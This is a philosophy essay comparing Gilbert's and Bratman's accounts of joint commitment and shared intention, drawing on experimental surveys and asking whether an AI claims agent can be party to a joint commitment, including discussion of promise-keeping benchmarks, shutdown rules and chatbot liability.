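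Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, compares a joint commitment to having promised. A person who has promised is in that state because of a past act and because nothing has since fulfilled or canceled the promise. The promise still binds someone who no longer intends to keep it, and it doesn't need a mind of its own to do so. The comparison suggests how a joint commitment can have an aim that is in nobody's private intentions without the group mind that Gilbert says she avoids. A shared intention of Bratman's kind, by contrast, lasts only as long as the individual intentions that make it up.

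Smith also defends Gilbert against Bratman's charge that she adds a new basic element when familiar ones would be enough. Smith argues that agreeing to do something is enough to produce a joint commitment, and that agreements are as familiar as intentions. But Gilbert explains agreements themselves as joint commitments, so Smith's argument shows when people have a joint commitment without explaining what one is. Gilbert's own reply is that joint commitment is worth adding because it explains many other things, including collective beliefs like the dress code committee's view on spandex.

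Bratman thinks the insincere walkers have no shared intention. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that our ordinary idea of acting together combines a rough understanding of what acting together is with a rough understanding of what people who do it normally owe each other. In his view, Gilbert makes these obligations part of what acting together is. Bratman accepts that José and Marta may have obligations because of their agreement, and that each may be open to criticism. But a shared intention is supposed to explain how people coordinate, and José and Marta have private intentions that would explain why their walk breaks down.

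Gilbert can reply that the agreement may still get the two walkers to the bank. Perhaps neither wants to be the one who spoils the walk, so both keep going, and in that case their collective goal does explain what they do. Bratman also allows that recognizing an obligation might lead people to form the matching intentions, and on his account a shared intention could then result. Gilbert and Bratman still disagree about the part of the walk where the obligation exists but the intentions don't. Bratman's view seems more natural there, at least if we want to know what the two walkers are trying to do.

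Kopec and Miller (2018) make the same point with a larger group in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*. (This is Seumas Miller, who explains joint action through ends that each person has individually.) A government at war asks for volunteers to build a bridge. The volunteers all happen to be conscientious objectors who secretly plan to thwart the war effort. They publicly agree to build the bridge as a team, but each then sabotages the work, for example by losing equipment or botching the concrete, until the project fails. An official who discovers this tells her superior that the volunteers don't really share an intention to build the bridge. Kopec and Miller find it obvious that she is right, yet the volunteers openly agreed, which Gilbert considers enough for a joint commitment.

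Gilbert does require each party to be ready for the commitment, not merely to seem so. Kopec and Miller consider whether this means that each must intend to build the bridge at the start. They answer that the volunteers could have become objectors later, after learning that the war was unjust. They also ask why private intentions would matter so much when people make the commitment and so little afterward. However, being ready to be bound is different from intending to comply. A tenant can sign a lease, accepting that it binds him, while planning to skip the last month's rent. On this reading Gilbert's view is consistent, but she has to say that the volunteers share an intention to build a bridge that all of them are sabotaging. It would be more natural to say that they have all gone back on an agreement.

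### What other people say about Ned and Olive

Gilbert's favorite example of disjunction concerns two people, Ned and Olive, hiking up a hill. Ned decides early on to go only halfway but doesn't tell Olive, who has secretly decided the same. When they meet Pam, Olive tells her that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's statement is true. Bratman thinks that once Ned has changed his mind, they no longer have a shared intention.

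Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested the example on people with no stake in the debate. In their first experiment, 92 people read one of three stories and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Olive's statement was accurate. The average was 4.56 when both hikers still meant to reach the top and 2.43 when both had secretly given up. This was no higher than the 2.86 average among people who read that Olive had set out alone and come across Ned on the path. Ratings of whether the two had a commitment to reach the top showed much the same pattern, at 4.08, 2.43 and 2.89. The researchers then asked 91 more people, replacing "our intention" with the more everyday "we will walk to the top of the hill", and got similar results.

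These results are stronger evidence against Gilbert than most surveys would be against a philosopher, because she holds that people who share an intention understand what it involves. One weakness of the experiment is that Olive has already given up on the summit when she speaks to Pam, so readers may have rated her statement lower because it was misleading. This wouldn't explain why they also saw less of a commitment. Michael and Butterfill also point out that both parties in their stories had changed their minds. Gilbert could still be right that a shared intention survives when only one of them has.

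A third experiment, with 63 people, had more even results. In it, two friends decide to play five sets of tennis, but during the second set each privately decides to stop after that set. People agreed that the friends were playing a five-set match almost as strongly as when neither had changed their mind (3.47 against 3.88, a difference that could easily be chance), but they saw less of a commitment (2.83 against 3.70).

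### The Decider

Gilbert thinks Bratman's account makes acting together too fragile. To show this, she invents a customer, "the Decider", or Dee for short, who wants to buy some human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. The story alludes to Bratman's method of imagining simple creatures and adding one capacity at a time. A Bratman firm and a Gilbert firm compete for the order.

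Dee notices that in the Bratman firm's creatures each one's intention lasts only as long as the other's, although each controls its own. She worries that one might change its mind halfway up the steps. The firm offers to add a moral sense but can't guarantee the results, since a creature might adopt Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness and conclude that it may quit whenever it likes. The Gilbert firm's creatures can make joint commitments, and they know that none of them can cancel a commitment alone and that the others may rebuke a deserter. Dee worries that they will live in fear of rebuke. The firm assures her that rebukes are optional, and that when one creature struggles, the best way to keep the commitment is often to help it. She signs with the Gilbert firm.

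Bratman can answer that when one person assures another and the other relies on it, the first usually acquires an ordinary moral obligation, which helps keep their intentions coordinated. He thinks such obligations are very common when people act together, but that they support a shared intention and are not part of it. He can also point to his norm of stability, which counts against dropping a plan without a reason. Gilbert replies that some people recognize no such moral obligation, and that even an unreasonable change of mind ends a personal intention.

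Smith thinks the two accounts place much the same demands on participants. Both require them to find a way to work together, to persist through difficulties and to help a partner who flags. But any participant can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by ceasing to intend, while the parties to a joint commitment can end it only by fulfilling it or agreeing to drop it.

That difference is real, but Dee gets less from it than she thinks. She wants her table at the top of the steps, but if one creature walks off, the joint commitment survives and the table stays where it is. By disjunction, the commitment could hold even while both creatures were plotting to drop the table. Dee gets a deserter that knows it is in the wrong and partners who can tell it so, which is useful only if the creatures care. Her choice also shows at most that it is useful for people who act together to have obligations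 to one another. Bratman could agree with that, and with her choice, and still deny that the obligations are part of what acting together is.

### Do people think they owe each other anything?

Bratman's best-known case against built-in obligations closely resembles Patty and Fred's walk. Two people see each other at 65th Street and walk down Fifth Avenue together, chatting, until one of them leaves at 59th. Bratman thinks it is a strain to say that either needed the other's permission. Gilbert can use her example to agree with him and keep her theory, because the two understood all along that either could leave. She answers similarly about two singers who each openly reserve the right to stop, saying they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations.

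If we credit people with a special understanding whenever they feel free to leave, no case could count against concurrence. Kopec and Miller tried to find a case where that answer isn't available. A store manager picks two strangers and offers each of them a $500 gift certificate if together they can bring her the ingredients for an ice cream sundae within twenty seconds. The ingredients are shelved too far apart for one person to fetch them all in time. The buzzer goes off before the strangers can say anything. They sprint to opposite sides of the store, each glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. Kopec and Miller argue that the two shared an intention but had no time to commit themselves to anything, and that if one had wandered off to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her.

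The glance is a problem for this example because Gilbert thinks people can express readiness without words, as the pair bound for London did, and two strangers who set off and look back at each other may be doing so. If one of them abandoned the race after the look, it would seem natural for the other to say, "Hey, I thought we were doing this!" Kopec and Miller would attribute the complaint to a general duty not to deprive someone of $500 when helping takes so little effort. They suggest replacing the prize with a mention over the store's loudspeaker, and they expect the complaint to disappear. It does get weaker, but it's hard to say whether it disappears.

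Because philosophers' intuitions diverge so much here, two philosophers, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, ran experiments. *Normativity in joint action* reports six studies in which American adults read short stories and answered questions on a scale from 0 to 6. In one, 153 people read about Will, whose car has broken down, and Alexander, who passes by. Alexander either walks on, helps to push for a few seconds, or says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. In both stories where he helps, he then leaves without a word. The median rating of his obligation to tell Will that he was leaving was 0 if he never helped, 4 if he helped briefly and 3.5 if he helped for longer. People gave similar ratings in all three stories for whether he had an obligation to help in the first place, so that doesn't explain the difference.

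Asked about the Fifth Avenue walk, 171 people judged that someone who leaves a companion is more obliged to say so than someone who has merely been walking beside a stranger. Another 160 were asked whether the person left behind has a right to call out the one who leaves. The medians were 0 for strangers and 1 for people who had been chatting, so the right was detectable but slight. People also made the reverse inference. When 161 people read about two men leaving an elevator, they were more inclined to think the men were together if the one in front turned and told the other to hurry up.

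These results are awkward for Bratman, who used the walk as an example of acting together without obligations. But Gilbert's account requires people to see a duty to get the other's agreement, not just to let them know. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, tested this by asking 214 people whether someone who leaves the walk has to seek permission. The median was 0 for strangers and for people who chatted, 1 for people who chatted, laughed and kept pace with each other, and 3 for people who had promised to walk together. In a follow-up, 192 people read about the chatting pair, and the median was 5 for a duty to tell the other and 1 for a duty to ask permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that the duty to ask permission comes with promising, and that simply acting together requires people only to give notice.

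The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that Gomez-Lavin and Rachar had asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" ask permission, and there are many things we should do but don't have to. In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) put the permission question to 101 new people using "should". The ratings didn't differ significantly from the old ones, and for the chatting pair they were, if anything, slightly lower. The new participants came from a different recruitment website, which makes the comparison less clean, but it would be surprising if wording explained a gap as large as the one between 5 and 1.

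A more serious difficulty is that the chatting pair are very like Patty and Fred. Gilbert would also say that they needn't ask permission, since they clearly understand that either may leave. The people who promised to walk together are more like José and Marta, who have a destination and perhaps an agreement. So the low ratings don't refute concurrence, but they do suggest that Gilbert has the default backwards. Ordinary people seem to assume that anyone may leave, with notice, unless the parties have done something to change that.

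The experiments favor Gilbert more clearly on immoral acts. Bratman thinks that when a group is doing something terrible, a member who insists on what the others owe is bluffing. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, had 326 people read about two men at a cash machine, one of whom leaves partway through. When the men were breaking into the machine together, the median rating of the leaver's obligation to say he was leaving was 5. When they were collecting money from a faulty machine to return it to the bank, the median was 2. So people seem to think that partners in crime have obligations to each other. But they may just think that the leaver should warn his partner, because a burglar whose partner leaves without a word is in more danger of getting caught than someone returning lost money.

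In some of these studies people saw little obligation of any sort, perhaps partly because of the word itself. Michael and Butterfill found low ratings of obligation for their hikers and tennis players whether or not the pair had changed their minds, and they suspect that the word is too strong for a casual outing. In *Experiencing coordination and commitment in joint action* (2025), Michael, Kabrel and colleagues interviewed eight Ukrainians and seven Italians about videos in which a passer-by helps a stranger clear a pile of sand. Nearly everyone resisted saying that the helper had an obligation, and one Italian found the word "too legal". Yet several thought that anyone who starts helping should carry on, and there was a strong feeling that the helper couldn't simply walk away. One Ukrainian said the helper could stop if he liked but had to say goodbye, perhaps with an excuse.

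How readily people speak of obligation also depends on where they live. *The Sense of Commitment in Joint Action* (Michael, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) compared people in India and the United Kingdom. Indian participants were about ten times as likely to say that someone who had started helping was obliged to go on, but the two groups didn't differ consistently in how long they said they would continue. If Gilbert's obligations are part of what people understand when they act together, it is odd that two groups who expect to behave similarly should disagree so sharply about whether the obligations exist. Her best reply is that "obligation" was never the clearest word for what she means. She prefers to talk about who has the standing to demand or rebuke, and people who find "obligation" too legal a word may still feel entitled to call after a helper who walks off without saying goodbye.

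## Whether an AI system can be party to a joint commitment

Nothing in Gilbert's account mentions brains or biology. For Clerk to share an intention with Ben in her sense, it would have to do what José and Marta do when one asks "Shall we go to the bank?" and the other says "Sure." Gilbert doesn't write out a checklist for parties, but her account implies one:

1. A party is ready to be committed, and its words express that readiness.
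2. The commitment binds it, so it constrains what the party does later.
3. The other parties can call it to account if it falls short.
4. It has the standing to make demands of the others and to rebuke them.
5. No party can drop the arrangement at will, unless they all understand that this is allowed.

Tests of current systems provide some evidence about readiness and being bound, and less about accountability. Standing and release depend at least as much on what people owe Clerk, which no test of Clerk can determine.

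### Saying "will do"

Suppose Ben asks Clerk to hold the water-damage claims until he is back from leave, and Clerk answers "Will do." The answer alone is weak evidence that Clerk is ready to commit, just as its use of "we" is weak evidence of a we-intention. Clerk's actions while answering are better evidence. Tang and colleagues call a promise *anchored* if the agent, in the same turn, uses the tool that will let it keep the promise, for example by scheduling a reminder. A person who says "I'll be there" while writing the date in a diary gives similar evidence.

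But a calendar program also sets reminders on request, and nobody thinks it is ready to be committed. Gilbert's parties must be ready to be committed *with* someone, which takes more than being ready to do the task. Someone who follows Searle will say that no state of Clerk's could be this kind of readiness. Bratman's functional approach allows us to set that objection aside and at least ask whether Clerk treats the arrangement as one in which Ben has a say. If it does, Clerk should respond differently depending on who tries to call the arrangement off.

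### Who can cancel the booking

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested almost exactly this in a company chat channel where a whole team shares one assistant. Typically, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. After some unrelated messages, someone cancels the request. It may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The test is whether the assistant books the room when the agenda later becomes final.

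Wei and colleagues hold that only the person who received the promise, someone that person names, or someone whom the company's policy authorizes can release the assistant from it. Alice's manager can't cancel the promise just by being her manager. They call this authority *standing*, a term they take from the philosophy of promising. Gilbert's rule is slightly different, because José needs Marta's agreement to cancel, while Alice can release the assistant without asking for its agreement. But under both rules, the power to cancel depends on who the arrangement is between.

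Most of the six models made one of two mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, went ahead in 69 percent of runs after Alice herself had canceled, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few messages earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but it dropped the promise on an ordinary colleague's direct word in 83 percent of runs and on the manager's in every run, mostly without asking Alice. When Alice canceled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs.

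Sol did much better once Wei and colleagues told it that a promise belongs to the person who received it and that only they or someone they name can release it. Stating this in two short sentences cut Sol's unauthorized cancellations from 28 to 7 percent. This figure includes hints as well as direct cancellations, and excludes the manager's. A fuller paragraph of company policy cut unauthorized cancellations to 1 percent, and under that policy Sol checked with Alice every time a colleague reported second-hand that she had canceled.

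A capable model can keep track of whom it owes something, but by default it tends to accept a direct cancellation from any person on the team. Gilbert thinks that people who make joint commitments already understand that outsiders can't cancel them. Sol seems able to apply this rule but not to recognize when it applies. Sol compares better with people than this suggests, since plenty of office workers would also take a colleague's word that nobody needed the room anymore.

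The experiment is an awkward test of Gilbert's conditions because none of the models had expressed readiness for anything. To keep the episodes comparable, Wei and colleagues wrote the assistant's promise themselves and placed it in the conversation, so the models found promises already made under their names. But an agent like Clerk learns about much of its own past in this way, because it starts afresh for each claim and knows what it has promised Ben only from its notes.

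Being bound therefore depends heavily on record-keeping. Sol failed to keep 17 percent of the promises that nobody had canceled, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to keep 64 percent, although some of these failures came from one type of task that left out a detail the models needed. When the agents kept their own list of commitments, four out of five models stopped carrying out canceled promises. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, was 49 percent accurate with the policy alone and 83 percent accurate with both the policy and the list. People also use diaries to help bind themselves, so the list doesn't count against Clerk.

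### Telling Clerk off

If Clerk forgets the water-damage claims, Ben can complain to it. Whether this amounts to calling Clerk to account depends on which kind of expectation Clerk has failed to meet. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues distinguish two kinds in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). If a friend who always orders beer orders wine, you may be surprised, but you have no complaint. If he won't give up his subway seat to an older passenger, you may feel entitled to tell him off. On their view, commitments create expectations of the second kind.

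They sketch how a museum guide robot could handle such expectations in both directions. If the visitor stops following, the robot halts, looks back and asks whether everything is all right. If the robot goes too fast and the visitor calls "Wait for me!", it apologizes and slows down. They had not built the system when they wrote, but nothing in the sketch would be hard for a current agent. The robot would both answer complaints and make them, which are the outward signs of accountability and standing.

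In an abstract for the Collective Intentionality conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020), the philosopher Raul Hakli argues that robots lack the autonomy that makes someone fit to be held responsible, so they aren't proper subjects of commitments or proper participants in joint action. Hakli thinks we can still program them to behave as participants would and, for practical purposes, take a "social stance" toward them. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn give a reason to doubt that sanctions can work on chatbots. People who say false things are harmed by losing credibility, but a system that has no interests of its own can't be harmed this way.

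Gilbert can reply to Butlin and Viebahn that Marta's standing to rebuke José doesn't depend on the rebuke hurting him. Even if he didn't care what anyone thought of him, she would still have that standing and a passer-by still wouldn't. She does need José to be able to take the rebuke as coming from her in particular and do something about it. Clerk might meet this condition if Ben's complaint about the claims led it to act in a way that the same complaint from a stranger would not. Under the fuller policy, Sol shows roughly this kind of sensitivity, though to cancellations rather than complaints.

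Hakli has a deeper doubt, about whether Clerk can be responsible for anything at all. But the obligations Gilbert describes are not moral ones, as her example of the bank robbers illustrates. Her account therefore allows for a party that is accountable to its partners without being morally responsible. It is hard to tell from human cases whether such a party could exist, because the people we hold to their agreements are nearly always people we also hold morally responsible.

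### Closing the tab

If the commitment is joint, Ben must also owe something to Clerk. An argument by the philosopher Mahrad Almotahari applies directly here, although its topic is whether language models can assert things. It starts, in effect, with the kind of obligation Gilbert describes. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a train station whether she needs help, and as she starts to explain, you say you were only curious and wish her luck. You owed her more than that because you started the exchange.

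Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that a chatbot can't be a cooperative speaker or give anyone its word because it lacks what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. When people are doing something that succeeds only if they cooperate, anyone who accepts this respect without returning it is "mooching". So if a chatbot had respect for you, you would owe it respect in return, just as you owe a friend an apology or an explanation if you walk off while they are mid-sentence. But you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still replying, so it must have no respect for you. People may still learn things from chatbots, perhaps in something like the way monkeys learn from one another's calls.

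Almotahari argues that saying chatbots have only "quasi-respect" and make only "quasi-assertions" doesn't help, because if quasi-respect played the same role in conversation as respect, we would owe quasi-respect in return too.

Gilbert's example of Patty and Fred suggests a reply. Patty owes Fred no apology for leaving, because both understand that either of them may go, and people seem to open a chat window with the same understanding. Almotahari could answer that Patty at least says "I'm stopping here", whereas users leave a chatbot without notice. Most people surveyed about the Fifth Avenue walk thought that a companion who leaves should give notice.

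A better reply uses an exception that Almotahari allows. Adults who talk with small children can respect them without being owed respect in return, because the adult is more capable and does most of the work in the conversation. A chatbot that knows more than its user and carries most of the conversation might be in the adult's position. Almotahari says that talk with small children isn't fully cooperative conversation, and could say the same here. But then the fact that we owe the chatbot nothing would show that the exchange is lopsided, and would no longer show that the chatbot lacks a disposition to weigh what the user wants. Almotahari also suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because disrespect can't make them "feel small". That seems plausible, but a system that can't be hurt in this way could still take its user's aims into account.

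For joint commitment, the observation about the tab is more troubling than the argument Almotahari builds on it. Even if Clerk's dispositions were perfect, a commitment that ran only from Clerk to Ben would not be joint. Gilbert, however, explains what José owes Marta by the fact that they decided together what they would do, not by Marta's feelings. The question is therefore whether Ben or Ana can decide anything with Clerk that they are not then free to rescind alone.

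### The switch

AI developers increasingly require their models to accept being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of the rules it wants its models to follow, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes the draft as reflecting a growing concern in the industry. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

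Anthropic asks for something similar in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should not undermine people's legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, but it may object and may decline to help with things it thinks are wrong.

These rules may still allow joint commitment, because stopping someone is different from releasing them. Gilbert's parties can't normally end a commitment alone, and here one side holds a switch. But suppose José is a doctor on call, and the hospital can summon him while he and Marta are walking to the bank. The hospital can stop José walking, but it can't cancel his agreement with Marta, and both of them knew about the pager when they set out. Ana's switch could work in the same way between Ben and Clerk. If Ana turns Clerk off on Tuesday, by Wei and colleagues' rule she hasn't released it from its promise to Ben, unless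 the company's policy gives her that power. The promise goes unkept, and somebody ought to tell Ben. An agent under rules like Microsoft's shouldn't promise to hold the claims whatever happens, but people seldom promise that either.

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) includes a similar case. Three friends have a joint commitment, and one of them stops answering the group chat. In the formal model, she has violated the commitment, while the other two still have the commitments they had before. Clerk's silence after Ana turned it off would look the same to Ben. But it would be strange to accuse Clerk of a violation, as it would be to accuse the friend if her phone had broken. Any complaint Ben has would be against Ana.

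The case is harder when the person who can stop the AI is also the other party. Suppose Ana and Clerk arrange that Clerk will spend the month on a backlog of old claims and that Ana won't give it other work until it finishes. Ana can stop Clerk at any time without giving a reason, but Clerk may not simply walk away. This doesn't necessarily rule out a joint commitment. A lease that lets only the tenant leave early is still a lease, because the rent is due until the tenant uses that right. Gilbert also allows one party to have special powers that come from an earlier joint commitment, as when José leaves the choice of outings to Marta. He could equally have agreed that she may call off the vacation.

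But José helped give Marta her power, whereas Ana had her switch before Clerk said anything, and Clerk accepts it because its developer trained it to. Gilbert has argued that even a coerced agreement binds the parties in her sense, so Clerk's lack of much choice doesn't rule out a commitment. Training differs from coercion because it shapes what Clerk is ready to accept, whereas a robber puts pressure on someone who already has a will of their own. Upbringing also shapes what people are ready to accept, though much less precisely and usually not for the benefit of the person they will later make agreements with.

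The other worry is that Ana may not have committed herself to anything. If she can end the arrangement whenever she likes and also ignore its terms while it lasts, her promise is what lawyers call illusory. So whether she is bound depends on what she owes Clerk before she uses the switch, such as whether Clerk would be entitled to complain if she handed it new work in the second week.

Clerk can certainly object if Ana switches it off. The switch gives her the power to stop Clerk, but it doesn't show that she has the authority to go back on what they arranged. A dismissed employee can hand over the keys and still protest that the firm had promised another month. Anthropic's published rules likewise allow Claude to object while complying. Accepting shutdown is therefore compatible with having standing to rebuke the person who orders it.

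Today there seems to be nothing on Ana's side on which to base the rebuke. If she breaks the arrangement, she may waste the insurer's money, delay some claimants or upset Ben's schedule, and any of them might have a complaint. But suppose she owns the business, has no staff and harms no customer. Then she has changed her mind about how to use her software, as José does when he goes back to drinking coffee, and it's hard to name anyone she has wronged.

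Someone might object that this is prejudice, and that obligations arise from what the parties openly express, whatever one of them later feels. Gilbert would agree about feelings, but she also requires Ana to express readiness to be bound together with Clerk, and managers who assign a month's work to software don't normally do that. If a manager sincerely did, this obstacle would be gone, and the open question would be whether Clerk was ready too. Developers have made some moves in this direction. Anthropic says in its constitution that it will try to explain its reasoning to Claude and seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. That is closer to how one addresses a party than a tool, although "will try" leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has done enough.

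### Speaking for the insurer

Most philosophers who write about promises by chatbots think the party to the promise is someone other than the chatbot. If Clerk writes to a claimant "We will pay you $4,000 by Friday", they think the insurer has promised and Clerk is its mouthpiece. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes several of them before disagreeing. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for its promises. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel attribute what such systems say to the people or companies behind them.

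Courts and legislatures have taken the same view. In a 2024 Canadian case, Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected the idea, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to decide whether anyone had made a promise.

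The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted since 1999, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracting as a template for countries. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system for that purpose. Neither text makes the program a party to the contract. In Gilbert's terms, the insurer and the claimant would be jointly committed, and Clerk would only convey the insurer's readiness.

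Even a ticket machine can convey someone's readiness, so the law's treatment of Clerk is no evidence that Clerk couldn't be a party in its own right. A lawyer who signs for a client can still make promises of her own. But a representative needs the right connection to whoever it speaks for. One of the empty commitments Tang and colleagues define is "A colleague will call you back", said by an agent that can't pass the request on. If Clerk writes this about Ben, the insurer may have to answer for it, but Ben hasn't committed to anything.

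Löhr accepts the mouthpiece view for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through a voice assistant and get socks, the shop owes you an apology. He thinks the view fails for assistants that go on learning from their users, such as one that is told to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. The manufacturer had warned that it would make mistakes while it learned, and technicians find nothing wrong with it, so the owner has no complaint against the manufacturer. Yet the assistant said it would turn on the oven, and a promise is always owed by someone to someone. Löhr calls the absence of anyone who owes it a "speech act responsibility gap". He thinks we must either widen our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

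The oven is a doubtful example because its owner knowingly bought something that would make mistakes, so it is natural to conclude that nobody promised a hot dinner. Löhr answers that we can't describe such exchanges without words like "promise". But as Almotahari points out, we already say that a printer "says" the ink is low, and nobody thinks the printer has made a promise. The oven example also doesn't carry over to the claimant. The insurer uses Clerk to deal with other people, who never agreed to put up with its mistakes while it learns, and Air Canada's defeat suggests that a tribunal would be unlikely to accept its learning as an excuse.

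Löhr's objection has more force inside the team. When Clerk tells Ben "I'll hold those claims for you", the mouthpiece view implies that the insurer has promised this to its own employee. But nobody at the insurer meant to promise it, and if the claims weren't held, Ben probably wouldn't complain that the insurer had broken a promise to him. A human colleague who said the same thing would have committed herself. If Clerk can't do that, nobody owes it to Ben in particular to hold the claims, and he only has good reason to expect that they will be held.

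That may be the right description. Suppose the insurer replaces the model behind Clerk and passes on the notes. The new model reads that Clerk promised to hold the claims, and holds them. Someone hired to replace a colleague might also do what the colleague had promised, as a courtesy or because it was now part of the job, but the promise would still be the old colleague's. With Clerk, there is no old colleague it could belong to. Only the role lasts from one model to the next, and the insurer maintains that role, which makes the insurer a more natural bearer of the obligation than Löhr allows.

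### Twelve letters or three

People can feel committed to a machine whether or not it can be party to a joint commitment. In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues had 26 people each play a computer game with a partner. The participant steered a snake left and right toward apples, and the partner steered it up and down. Apples appeared ever more slowly, nobody earned anything by collecting them, and the participant could end each round at any time by pressing a key. How long people kept playing therefore served as a measure of commitment.

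The participants believed that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and watched videos of it practicing. They also believed that the robot had to decipher a string of distorted letters to unlock the game before each round. The string had three characters in half of the rounds and twelve in the other half, and the robot seemed to need much more time for the long strings. People played for 83.5 seconds on average after the long strings and 74.0 seconds after the short ones. The difference is modest and the sample small. The researchers also had to exclude six people who had not finished enough rounds within the hour, probably including some of the most persistent players.

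Participants also waited longer for the long strings, which may have made them want to get more out of the round. An earlier experiment by two of the researchers makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. It used the same game, but participants knew their partner was an algorithm, and the length of the string made no difference. It did make a difference when they believed they were playing with a person.

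A later study, *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment* (Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, 2022), used a real robot, iCub, which people taught by demonstration. The researchers expected people to put more effort into repeating a demonstration, by slowing down and breaking up their movements, if the robot had adapted to them. People did so only when they met the adaptive robot after an unadaptive one, so they seem to have been responding more to an improvement in the robot's behavior than to how good that behavior was.

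These experiments measure what Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, call a sense of commitment, which makes people readier to contribute to someone else's goals and to rely on that person's contributions. It differs from a joint commitment. In the snake game, a program moved the snake and the display of letters was a recording, so the players felt committed to a robot partner that didn't exist, rather like the person in Searle's example who hallucinates a helper. The feeling also seems to depend on what people believe about their partner. In the earlier experiment, people knew from the start that they were playing with an algorithm, and its apparent effort made no difference. A joint commitment doesn't depend on the feeling. José is bound to Marta even if he feels nothing, and a guest who stays late at a dull party because the host went to so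 much trouble over the food may never have agreed to stay.

Almotahari discusses people who feel they should be polite to chatbots, and suggests where such feelings might come from. Some video-game players dislike hurting virtual animals even though they know the animals aren't real. They are playing along with a pretense, and the feelings that go with it carry over into the rest of their lives.

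Designers still have reasons to encourage this feeling of commitment. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, argue that it could make people more patient with a robot that works badly, more willing to teach it, and more vigilant when it works so smoothly that watching it becomes boring. Greater vigilance would help Ana, who has not overruled Clerk for a year. If Clerk showed a few signs of effort, she might keep reading its decisions, but she might also be slower to use the switch, out of loyalty to a system that may have no obligations to her.

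## How the three accounts explain authority in organizations

Ana's job gives her the authority to switch Clerk off and to tell Ben which claims to handle. Examples of cooks, travelers and walkers don't explain what a job like hers consists of. Two people making a sauce both want the sauce and have no boss, whereas a large insurer has hundreds of bosses and many employees who don't much care how the company does as long as it pays them on time.

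### The painters who don't care about the house

In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) attributes this gap to philosophers writing about people of equal standing and assuming that everyone involved wants the activity to succeed. In most work that people do in large numbers, the participants differ in standing and not all of them want the activity to succeed.

In Shapiro's example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says, and both accept. He has Baker scrape the old paint off a house while Charlie follows behind, putting on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that it doesn't matter to him, because he'll be paid anyway. Someone who intended that the two of them paint the house would do something, such as picking up the brush, calling Abel or trying to change Charlie's mind. Baker does nothing, which suggests that he only ever intended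 to do what Abel told him. Yet Shapiro thinks that if Charlie relents and finishes the job, the two have intentionally painted the house together without sharing an intention to do so.

Shapiro calls such people alienated. The problem is that each of them is paid for a part of the work, whatever becomes of the whole. Most salaried jobs have such terms. Dilbert, the comic-strip office worker, might write code for Microsoft's next operating system without caring whether it works. Disliking the employer doesn't rule out a shared intention. If Abel paid only for a finished house, Baker and Charlie would both have reason to see it finished, and they could share an intention to paint it even if they hated Abel.

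Large organizations pose a separate problem for Bratman's account. On that account, I can intend that *we* do something if your intention and mine depend on each other. Most employees of a large company have never heard of one another, so their intentions can't depend on each other. Shapiro mentions a telephone company's bookkeeper in Omaha and a line installer in Los Angeles. It would be odd to say that they work together, though both take part in what the company does.

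Shapiro treats Bratman's conditions as necessary for sharing an intention, whereas Bratman claims only that they are sufficient. So Bratman can agree that Baker and Charlie act together in some other way, but then his original account doesn't explain what most people do at work. One could also doubt that Baker and Charlie act together in any interesting sense. They jointly caused the house to be painted, but people can jointly cause something without acting together, as when noise from two neighbors wakes a baby.

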